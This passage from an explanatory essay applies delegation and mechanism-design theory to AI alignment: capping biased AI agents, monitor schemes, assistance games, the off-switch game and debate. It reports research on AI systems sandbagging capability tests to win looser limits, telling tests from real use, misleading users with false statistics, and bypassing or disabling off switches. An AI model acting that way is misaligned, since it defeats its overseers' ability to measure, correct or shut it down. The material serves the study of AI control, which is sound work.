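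Bengt Holmstrom proved that no other set of permitted amounts does better than a cap in the spending example. Suppose head office also banned amounts between 0.4 and 0.6. A manager who wanted to spend 0.45 would spend 0.4, and one who wanted to spend 0.55 would spend 0.6. Average overspending in this range would stay the same, but the amounts would fit the projects less well. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano found in 1991 that a single range of permitted choices is still best when the agent's bias varies with θ, unless the bias varies too strongly, in which case the principal should allow only two options.

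*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies the problem under more general conditions. It shows that when the principal can't commit to payments that depend on the decision, it can do no better than commit to a set of permitted decisions. A single range of decisions is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. The paper applies the theory to regulating a monopoly that knows its own costs, where the regulator would set a maximum price.

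### What a cap needs instead of a measure

Head office never has to learn θ or judge the project's results, so the manager has no score to inflate. But it must control the spending it means to limit. If the cap applies to each invoice, the manager can split a project costing 1 into two invoices of 0.5. The cap then limits invoice size, a proxy for total spending that she can game. This violates the second premise of the argument for equilibrium reasoning, that the designer knows the agents' possible actions.

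Head office also needs to know the manager's bias. If it sets the cap at 0.8 but the true bias is 0.4, the expected loss is 0.088, slightly worse than giving her no discretion. The correct cap, 0.6, would reduce the loss to 0.075. If she wants to spend 0.2 too little rather than 0.2 too much, the cap never binds, and head office should have set a minimum of 0.2 instead.

Finally, head office has to keep its word. When the manager spends 0.6, head office can work out that the right amount was 0.4, and it will be tempted to cut her budget. If she expects this, she will ask for more, head office will treat her request only as advice, and the loss will rise from 0.029 to 0.061. The cap creates no such temptation, because when she spends 0.8, head office knows only that θ is at least 0.6, and its best estimate of θ is 0.8.

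A principal who makes similar decisions repeatedly can keep its word to protect its reputation. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) analyses a principal who deals with a series of agents, each for a short time. When the agents' bias is small, the principal does best to allow any decision up to a threshold, for almost all probabilities of the different circumstances.

A principal can also make some options unpleasant without banning them. *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2009) shows that the best arrangement can include pointless paperwork for certain choices, even though the principal indirectly bears some of the burden. A manager might fill in ten forms to spend 0.9 on an essential project, but not on a project that needs only 0.7.

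The capped manager overspends by 0.2 in six cases out of ten. Head office knows this and has already allowed for everything she does, which is all the modest claim requires. The strong claim fails because the loss would be zero if head office could see θ.

### Giving the agent a different objective

When a manager faces a rival, the owner can do better by hiring one whose goals differ from the owner's. The economist John Vickers showed this in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd developed the idea in 1987.

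Suppose two firms make the same product, and the price falls by 1 for each extra unit they sell between them. The gap between the maximum price and the cost of a unit is 1, so each firm earns 1 − q₁ − q₂ per unit, where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs. Firm 1's owner now announces that its manager will get a share of profit and a bonus for each unit sold, set so that the manager maximises profit plus 0.25 times output. The owner can reduce the manager's fixed salary to cover the cost of the bonus. The manager now wants to produce more, and firm 2's best response is to produce less.

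| Managers' objectives | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.111 and 0.111 |
| Only firm 1 adds a sales incentive | 0.50 and 0.25 | 0.125 and 0.063 |
| Both firms add a sales incentive | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.080 and 0.080 |

Firm 1 earns more because its manager does not maximise profit. But the other owner can also change its manager's incentives. When both owners choose incentives with the other's in mind, each adds 0.2 per unit, and both earn less than they would with managers who maximised profit. Neither owner wants to drop the incentive alone, because that firm would then earn only 0.071. Customers gain because total output rises from 0.67 to 0.80 and the price falls.

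The contract has to be visible to the rival and hard to change. With firm 2 producing 0.25, firm 1 would earn 0.141 by producing 0.375 instead of 0.50. If the contract were secret, firm 1's owner would therefore tell the manager to maximise profit. Firm 2 would expect this, and each firm would go back to producing 0.33.

The right distortion also depends on how the firms compete. If they sell slightly different products and compete on price, each owner wants a manager who charges more than a profit-maximising manager would, because this encourages the rival to charge more too. Both firms then earn more than they would if their managers maximised profit.

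Kenneth Rogoff made a related argument about central banks in 1985. Suppose the public wants zero inflation and output 2 points above its normal level, and minimises the square of inflation plus the square of the shortfall from that output target. As in Lucas's model, only unexpected inflation raises output, here by one point for each point of surprise. If people expect no inflation, a central bank that shares the public's aims will create 1 point of it. People learn to expect this, and the bank then has to create more inflation to surprise them. Inflation stops rising at 2 points, where the bank no longer finds more of it worthwhile. Output is then back at its normal level, so the public has inflation without any extra output.

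Suppose the government appoints a central banker who gives inflation four times as much weight as the public does. By the same reasoning, inflation settles at 0.5 and output is the same as before. The public is better off with this banker than with one who shares its priorities, provided the government can't overrule or replace the banker whenever surprise inflation looks attractive. But this banker also does less to steady the economy. If an unexpected shock reduces output, a banker with the public's priorities would offset half the fall, while this one offsets only a fifth. Rogoff therefore recommended a banker who cares more about inflation than the public does but still cares about output.

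In both examples, the principal deliberately gives the agent an objective that differs from the real goal. This is consistent with the fifth premise, that the designer's stated objective is the real goal, because the owner still compares contracts by profit and the government still judges bankers by the public's welfare.

### Officials who want to be re-elected

Voters delegate decisions to officials and reward them with re-election. Since voters often can't tell whether a decision was right, they may reward an official for doing what they already thought was right. An official who chooses a popular policy to get that reward is pandering.

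*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) asks when the public should decide for itself, when it should leave a decision to an elected politician, and when it should appoint a "judge", an official who never faces re-election. The model has two decisions, one before an election and one after it, each between two options. The option that looks better to the public really is better with probability p. Officials know which option is better. An official shares the public's aims with probability π and otherwise wants the opposite of what is good for the public. Officials value both staying in office and making the decision they prefer. Voters don't find out whether the first decision was right until after the election.

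If politicians care mostly about staying in office, they all choose the popular option before the election, so voters learn nothing about them from that choice. After the election, the politicians do as they like. If the popular option is right with probability p, and an official who is free to choose is right with probability π, the expected number of right decisions is p + π. A referendum on each of the two decisions gives 2p and a judge gives 2π, and the larger of these is always at least p + π.

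If politicians care mostly about the decision itself, they choose what they prefer, and voters re-elect those who made the popular choice. This removes some officials with the wrong aims, because the popular choice is more often the right one. The expected number of right decisions is then

π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)].

Suppose seven out of ten officials share the public's aims. The table gives the expected number of right decisions out of two.

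| Who decides | Popular option right 60% of the time | Popular option right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| A judge | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| A politician who mainly wants to stay in office | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| A politician who mainly cares about the decision | 1.44 | 1.53 |

A judge is therefore best when the public knows little about the issue and politicians are very keen to stay in office. Maskin and Tirole add that technical decisions are better left to judges, because a politician who plans to follow public opinion has less reason to study the question and may spend money on opinion polls instead. Politicians are better than judges for very important decisions, such as whether to go to war, because even an ambitious politician may care more about getting such a decision right than about the next election.

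When voters are likely enough to learn before the election whether a decision was right, politicians who badly want to stay in office make the right decision even if they would have preferred the wrong one. Re-election is then a good incentive because it depends on something close to the goal. It works less well when the majority gains at a minority's expense, since the majority may reward politicians for allowing this. Maskin and Tirole find that a judge is best when the risk to the minority is large enough, though a politician may be better when it is moderate.

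An official who shares all of the public's aims can also pander. Maskin and Tirole discuss a model by Canes-Wrone and colleagues (2001) in which incumbents want to appear competent. An official whose advice contradicts public opinion may follow public opinion anyway, because voters would take an unpopular choice as a sign of poor judgement.

What voters can observe also affects how officials spend public money. In Maskin and Tirole's *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, an official spends money on particular groups to show that she shares their concerns. If voters can't see how this affects the deficit, she runs a larger deficit than an official who doesn't face re-election. If they can see the effect but don't know how much she likes to spend, she may cut spending to look careful.

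Elected and appointed officials behave differently. Maskin and Tirole cite a study by Besley and Payne, which found that people file more employment-discrimination charges in American states where judges face re-election. Besley and Payne attribute this to the judges' incentives rather than to the kind of person who becomes a judge. Besley and Coate found that household electricity prices are lower in states that elect their regulators. Neither finding shows which officials make better decisions. Low electricity prices may mean that regulators serve customers well, or that they please voters now at the expense of investment in the network.

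### Several principals with an AI agent each

When several people delegate to AI agents that deal with one another, all the principals can do badly even if each agent does exactly what its principal wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives an example with two self-driving cars. Each car can take the motorway, which is worth 6, or a coastal road, which is worth 2. Congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the coastal road.

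| | Other car takes the motorway | Other car takes the coastal road |
|---|---|---|
| This car takes the motorway | 3 | 6 |
| This car takes the coastal road | 2 | 0 |

Suppose that, unlike in the original example, the passengers value the journeys the same way the cars do. The motorway is then each car's best choice whatever the other does, so both passengers get 3. If the cars took turns on the motorway, the passengers would average 4.

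Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1. Two concern control, meaning how well an agent serves its own principal:

- **Individual alignment** compares the preferences of an agent and its principal, after rescaling them so that the units don't matter. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- **Individual capability** is how close an agent comes to its best response, given what the others do, as a share of the range between its worst and best possible results.

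The other two concern cooperation between the agents:

- **Collective alignment** is how closely each agent's preferences match the welfare of the whole group.
- **Collective capability** is how far the agents improve on the worst equilibrium, as a share of the gap between it and the best possible total.

In the car example, both measures of control are 1 and collective capability is 0. If agents and principals measure their gains on the same scale and control is perfect, the average shortfall in the principals' welfare is at most

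(1 − collective capability) × (w* − w₀),

where w* is the best possible average and w₀ is the average in the worst equilibrium. For the cars this is 1 × (4 − 3) = 1, exactly what the passengers lose. The general bound adds terms for misaligned agents, for agents that make mistakes and for differences in scale.

The loss can be far larger than in the car example. Suppose two agents can each cooperate or not. Their principals get 99 each if both agents cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one agent cooperates, its principal gets 0 and the other principal gets 100. Refusing to cooperate is always an agent's best response, so each principal gets 1 instead of 99, even though its agent acted as the principal wanted. Sourbut and colleagues prove that with perfect control, the only equilibrium of such a game can be almost as bad as the worst possible result.

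More surprisingly, this remains true when the agents want almost the same thing, as in the traveller's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If they name the same number, both receive it. Otherwise, the agent who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Both do better when the numbers are high, but each gains by naming one less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

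Even perfect control and collective capability don't guarantee the highest total payoff for the principals. If one agent's scale exaggerates how much is at stake for its principal, agents that maximise their combined score will favour that principal. No principal could then do better without another doing worse, but the total may still be below the maximum.

In simulations of randomly generated games, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. When the games had only about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than capability because coordinating was fairly easy. Sourbut and colleagues also found that alignment is much easier to estimate than capability from a sample of outcomes. These results show how the measures behave across many games and are not evidence about how actual AI agents treat one another.

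Sourbut and colleagues don't consider how principals would respond to one another's choice of agent. The two-firm example suggests that these responses could make matters worse. In that example, both owners deliberately reduce their managers' alignment with them, and both earn lower profits. Principals who could publicly commit to particular AI agents might be tempted to do the same.

### AI systems whose alignment is unknown

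In standard models of delegation, the principal knows the agent's bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that this is unrealistic for AI systems, and considers when to delegate to an AI whose alignment and abilities are both uncertain. Alignment and ability both matter in the spending example. If an AI with a bias of 0.2 also misjudges θ, with errors that average zero and have a variance of 0.05, giving it full discretion leads to a loss of 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09, which is worse than the 0.083 from fixing the amount in advance.

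Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, work out the best cap for an AI that knows θ but has an unknown upward bias. If the possible biases aren't too large, the best cap is

1 − √(average squared bias).

For an AI whose bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, this gives a cap of about 0.78 and an expected loss of 0.033, compared with 0.050 under full discretion. Asking the AI about its bias doesn't help. The principal would want to give a less biased AI a looser cap, so a more biased AI would understate its bias.

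Testing the AI's abilities may help, depending on how ability and bias are related. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a capable AI can fail a test on purpose (sandbagging), but that a weak one can't pass a test beyond its abilities. Suppose a weak model can spend at most 0.8 and has a bias of 0.3, while a strong one can spend up to 1 and has a bias of 0.1. The principal wants to cap the weak model at 0.7 and the strong one at 0.9. The strong model gains nothing by failing the test, since that would lower its cap, and the weak one can't pass it, so the principal gets the same result as if it knew which model it had.

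If the strong model is more biased than the weak one, the principal would like to cap the strong model at 0.7 and the weak one at 0.8. But the strong model would then fail the test on purpose to get the higher cap. If the two are equally likely, the principal does best by capping both at about 0.78, and the test is useless. Developers who restrict their most capable models most tightly therefore give those models a reason to hide what they can do. This assumes that a model cares about its permissions and understands how the test affects them. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

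Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, limit the share of cases that an AI can influence. In one of their examples, 40 per cent of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if they need it and −1 if they don't. Without further information, a doctor would treat nobody. A helpful AI might use an attribute that splits the population into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and correctly report that everyone in the smaller group needs treatment. The average gain would then be 0.4 per patient.

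But a hostile AI could report that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This also adds up to 40 per cent, so the doctor can't disprove it from the figures she has. If in fact everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does, she treats the wrong 60 per cent of the population, and the average loss is 0.6. To limit the harm, she can give the AI only an attribute that singles out, say, 15 per cent of patients. The AI then can't persuade her to treat the other 85 per cent, because at most 47 per cent of them could need treatment. Her worst possible loss is 0.15, and so is her best possible gain.

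Like a spending cap, this limit works without a measure of the AI's performance. It also doesn't require the AI to play a best response, since it holds for anything the AI might report. However, the doctor must have reliable figures on how many patients need treatment and how common the attribute is.

Fudenberg and Liang also describe a proposal by Chen and colleagues (2024) to mix real tasks with tests that the AI can't distinguish from them. If the AI has imperfect memory and the principal can run enough tests, a misaligned AI either behaves well to avoid being caught or eventually reveals that it is misaligned, and the principal achieves the first best. This depends on the tests being convincing, but Bergemann and colleagues cite research by Needham and colleagues (2025), which found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use far better than chance.

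A principal could also have a weaker AI monitor a stronger one. In another model by Bergemann and colleagues, this monitor has its own bias and can see the stronger AI's bias but not the right action. The table shows the human's expected loss when the monitor's bias is 0.1.

| What the monitor can do | Strong AI has no bias | Strong AI has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the AI or replace it with a fixed action of 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
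| Limit the AI's choices | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the AI's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor with more power can correct a badly biased strong AI more fully, but it also imposes its own bias on a strong AI that needed no correction. The human should therefore give the monitor more power when the strong AI is likely to be badly biased, and less when the monitor is.

Bergemann and colleagues then design a list of reward schemes that achieves the first best even though the human doesn't know the monitor's exact bias. Each scheme cancels one possible bias of the strong AI, and the monitor has to choose the one that matches the AI's actual bias. Every scheme also offers a large reward for an absurdly high or low action, which the strong AI takes only if the monitor has chosen the wrong scheme. The monitor chooses honestly because it would dislike the absurd action far more than it would enjoy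 imposing its own bias.

This supports the strong claim within the model, but the bait increases the loss from honest mistakes. If the high action is 1.8, as in one of the paper's illustrations, and the monitor unknowingly underestimates the strong AI's bias by 0.05, the AI takes that action 5 per cent of the time, and the expected loss is about 0.036. A monitor with a bias of 0.1 that set rewards freely and made the same mistake would cause a loss of about 0.023.

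## AI designs that rest on an equilibrium

Spending caps and reward schemes control an AI system from outside, but two other proposals make the equilibrium part of the system's task. In an assistance game, an AI serves a person's goal, which it must infer from what the person says and does. In a debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, and the designer relies on honest arguments winning.

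### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines a game in which a human and an AI receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on θ, which describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the AI starts with only a probability for each possible value. Each sees what the other does, and the AI uses the human's actions to revise its probabilities. The AI aims to satisfy the human's desires, so a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

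Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that an assistance game removes a motive for deception. A system trained by RLHF can gain by fooling the people who rate it, but in an assistance game the payoff depends on what the human really wants, which a false impression doesn't change. The fifth premise of the argument for equilibrium reasoning, that the stated objective is the real goal, therefore holds by definition. But the AI can't observe θ, so it has to act on an estimate whose accuracy depends on its starting probabilities and its model of how people behave.

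In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the AI watches. The AI then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If she thinks only about her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The AI infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, but the AI makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the AI's. In the best equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth as much to her as 51 staples and 51 paperclips.

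People who know that an AI is learning from them have a reason to teach it, which can mean acting differently from how they would act alone. In simulations of a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn goals, an AI learned more from demonstrations chosen to teach than from demonstrations that collected the most reward.

The calculation assumes that both parties share a convention. This is the fourth premise, that the agents reach the equilibrium the designer computed. In another equilibrium, two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". A person with θ = 0.1 then makes two paperclips, gets 90 staples, and ends with 81.2, only slightly less than the 82.8 she gets under the natural convention. But if she follows the natural convention and the AI follows the reversed one, she gets 10.8. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that an AI's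 inference from an action depends on the human's whole plan, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the best pair of plans for parties who can coordinate perfectly beforehand, and leave the problem of coordination to later research.

### A written objective as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the objective a designer writes down as evidence about what she wants rather than as a target. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a destination quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes an objective that works well on a map of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava, which she never thought about. If the robot follows the objective literally, it may drive into the lava, because the objective doesn't penalise it.

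Their robot instead considers how likely the designer would have been to write this objective if her real preferences were w. They assume that this probability is proportional to

exp(β × true value under w of the behaviour that the objective produces on her map),

where β measures how good she is at writing objectives. An objective that produces a lot of grass-driving would be an odd choice for someone who dislikes grass, so the robot learns about grass. But on a map without lava, an objective that penalises lava leads to the same route as one that ignores it. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her choice, and remains unsure about it.

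Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose crossing it saves four steps, each with a reward of −1, and the robot thinks that entering lava is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot judge each route by its lowest reward under a sample of plausible objectives, so it goes round the lava.

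In the paper's simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than a literal one, even when it had no category for lava and had to rely on 50 raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when the designer's software first sorted all ground into dirt, grass or destination. The literal robot was then likely to find some lava wrongly labelled as the destination. The cautious robot had to infer the designer's objective from routes planned on the sorted ground, which was harder because the sorted ground has no simple relation to the raw readings.

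The caution has a drawback, since the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential. Their method also can't recover a preference that the robot never considered possible.

### The off-switch game

An AI that is unsure of its objective may also have a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that can act at once and disable its off switch, shut itself down, or propose the action and defer to a human, who allows it or presses the switch. The AI and the human each receive the action's value to the human, or 0 if the action doesn't happen.

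Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 6. If she errs with probability ε, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10ε = 6 − 10ε.

| | AI is 60% confident | AI is 95% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9 |
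| Shut down | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability ε | 6 − 10ε | 9.5 − 10ε |
| Deferring beats acting if | ε is below 0.4 | ε is below 0.05 |

With these payoffs, an AI that leans towards acting should defer exactly when the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI never loses by deferring to a human who always judges its proposed action correctly, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision is valuable to the AI because it depends on whether the action is good. A lightning strike that tripped the AI's off switch would carry no such information, so the AI would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

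They also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the AI's belief about the action's value is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring, compared with its better alternative, is

σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here s is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and c is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. The AI has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain, and less when her judgement is less reliable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not let the child switch it off.

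*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people's judgement is imperfect, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. But making the AI as uncertain as possible can lead to worse results. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10, and switching off 0. The action is good 95 per cent of the time, the human misjudges it 20 per cent of the time, and the designer has made the AI only 60 per cent confident that it is good. The AI will defer to the human and get 7.5 on average, when acting would have brought 9.

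### When an AI stops deferring

As an AI learns more about what people want, it has less reason to defer. At 99.9 per cent confidence, it defers only to someone who errs less than once in a thousand decisions. One reply is that the AI no longer needs to defer by then. If its confidence is justified, a human who errs once in a hundred decisions is better off when the AI ignores her, because acting is worth 9.98 and deferring to her is worth 9.89.

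But an AI can be overconfident. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that an action is good when such actions are good only 60 per cent of the time, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. The AI calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it acts. The true expected values are 2 for acting and 5.5 for deferring, so it should have deferred.

Carey (2017) pressed this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In his example, a risky option is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, with equal odds, and a safe option is worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error in its code, so it values the risky option at 2 or 54. That system takes the risk whatever the human says and whatever it learns about θ. In 5 per cent of all cases, the system is faulty and θ is 1, so it loses 50. This lowers the overall average by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can make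 up for. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates that obeying would be a mistake.

Carey then considers repairs. If programmers hard-wire the system to obey the switch, the human can order the safe option and shut down any system that disobeys, which gives an average payoff of 0.9. But if a faulty system can reach the risky option by a route without a switch, it will take that route. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound system shut down. A reward that exactly compensates the system for shutting down leaves it willing to avoid the switch for even a trivial gain.

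He concludes that an off switch should work even when the designers have made serious mistakes elsewhere, because that is when people need it. He recommends a small module that programmers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it, and thinks designers could build this into an assistance game. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also avoids relying on uncertainty alone. It proves that no single reward can meet five standard conditions for accepting correction in every environment where a system can shut down or can tamper with its reward. It instead proposes several rewards in strict order, so that the system considers its task only after satisfying the rewards for safety.

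### Private information

Even a correct AI may have a good reason to bypass a perfectly rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the available code is legacy or modern. Neither knows what the other knows, and all four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code.

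| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always defers, she should allow the code only on version 2.0, because allowing it on version 1.0 would lose 1 on average. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. She then knows that any code the AI asks about is modern, and she again allows it only on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

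Here the AI serves her interests by acting without asking, but she would find it hard to tell it from a faulty AI that does the same. If either party could tell the other everything it knows, they would run the code only when it suited the computer, and get a payoff of 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything the other does, that party can make every decision without loss. Better communication or more information never lowers the best achievable payoff. But when neither party knows everything the other does, giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often, and so can opening a limited communication channel between them. The model covers a single decision and assumes that asking the human does not itself reduce the payoff.

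An AI that serves several people faces the same problem as a voting system. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out that each person may misrepresent her preferences to influence the AI. They study people who reveal their preferences by first choosing options for themselves. Someone who makes a misleading choice gets an option she likes less, which weakens the incentive to mislead.

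### Objectives that leave something out

An AI that does not keep learning has a fixed objective, which will usually be incomplete. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give the example of a system that recommends content. Its owner cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100.

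Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, but its objective includes only revenue and engagement, which it raises equally.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The owner benefits at first, so someone who checked early would conclude that the objective was good. Further optimisation then does more and more harm.

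The damage stops at 14.1 only because no quality can fall below zero. Suppose instead that qualities can be negative, that two of them, x and y, can add up to at most 0, and that their total value is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each further drop in a quality lowers the total by more than the last. With both at 0, the total is −2. A system that measures only x and raises it to 3 pushes y down to −3 and the total to about −20. At x = 5, the total is about −148.

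Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in such cases, any fixed objective that omits a quality eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. The theorem requires that any change that continues indefinitely must end up impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted quality can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the first condition.

The model also assumes that gaining one quality eventually means losing another, as in the nail factory once it had no slack. But in practice, many things people value occur together. A recommender that makes its users miserable may lose them and the revenue they bring. A system with few available actions may be able to raise revenue only if it also keeps users content, while a more capable one might find another way. The theorem therefore shows where unlimited optimisation leads when trade-offs are unavoidable, but not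 how much optimisation a given system can do before it causes harm.

An objective can also fail even if it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight reward for a useful step towards a goal can be disastrous. Suppose finishing a project is worth 100 and takes about 100 days, and the objective also gives 5 for each day the system holds the money needed for the project. Finishing projects earns about 1 a day, while holding the money earns 5, so the system does better by never spending it.

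### Revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider what changes if a human can revise the objective at regular intervals. If the system can waste resources, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately, because it could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. They therefore assume that the system reduces one quality only to the extent that doing so helps it raise another.

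The human should then include the qualities that currently add the most value relative to how much of the limit they use. In the recommender example, slightly raising a quality from level s adds 1 to total value and uses 2s of the limit per unit of increase, so its priority is 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.17 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for the other two, so the owner's first objective was right. The priorities become equal when all four qualities reach 5, and the owner should stop there.

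Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions guarantee steady improvement as long as the system changes the world slowly relative to the time between revisions. The improvement may stop before the best result. To reach it, the system must also be able to leave everything outside the current objective unchanged. The human can then have the system trade the lowest-priority quality for the highest-priority one, and repeat this until all priorities are equal. They acknowledge that holding an unknown list of things constant is hard.

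Commitment is valuable in scoring and delegation, where a principal often loses by revising a rule. This advice differs because the system in this model pursues its current objective without considering the next one. A system that looked ahead would have a reason to prevent the revision, so the human must also keep the power to revise the objective.

### Training assistants

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with a few possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player wants to build a particular house, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 point for each incorrect block.

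A standard reinforcement learning method did poorly. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, a neural network predicts rewards and what the human will do next, and a separate search through possible futures uses these predictions to choose a move. The table shows results with a simulated human, on houses that did not appear in training.

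| | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| With the best standard assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It learned from corrections too. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one block, it removed the rest of the excess.

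However, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant as a best response to a fixed model of human behaviour, rather than computing an equilibrium in which people also adapt to it. They also used exact house plans to calculate the true reward during training, and nobody has such a plan for most of what people want from an AI.

Work on language models has focused on when to ask a question. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant on conversations with a simulated user. They told it the penalties for asking and for each word, and rewarded it for accuracy minus those penalties. It learned to adjust to the penalties, including values it had not seen in training, and became more accurate. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to similar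 conversations. It deliberately gives the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user it will face, which is more realistic than perfect knowledge.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a writing and coding assistant to complete only highly predictable text and leave the important choices to the user. The assistant doesn't have to infer the user's goal, but it also can't help with choices that depend on that goal.

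### Debate

An assistance game requires a human who can judge, or at least show, what she wants. Debate is meant for questions that are too hard for her to judge directly. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems defend opposing answers in short statements and a human picks the winner. They conjectured that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that honesty therefore wins in equilibrium.

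Suppose a ledger has 1,024 entries, and a judge has time to compare only one of them with its receipt. The first debater states the total. If the second disputes it, the first must give subtotals for the two halves of the ledger, and the second picks a half to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed half, and the judge checks that each pair of subtotals adds up to the disputed figure. After ten rounds a single entry remains, and the judge compares it with its receipt. If the total was false, at least one subtotal must be false in every round, so an honest opponent can keep choosing a false subtotal until a false entry remains. If the total was true and the first debater gives true subtotals, a dishonest opponent can only arrive at a true entry.

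Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play on both sides, a judge with limited time can settle far more questions through debate than by checking a single expert's argument. The proof doesn't limit how much computing power the debaters may need to play perfectly. Later theorists tried to close this gap, and according to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a 2023 result covers debaters with limited computing power and a judge with even less.

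### Errors that nobody can find

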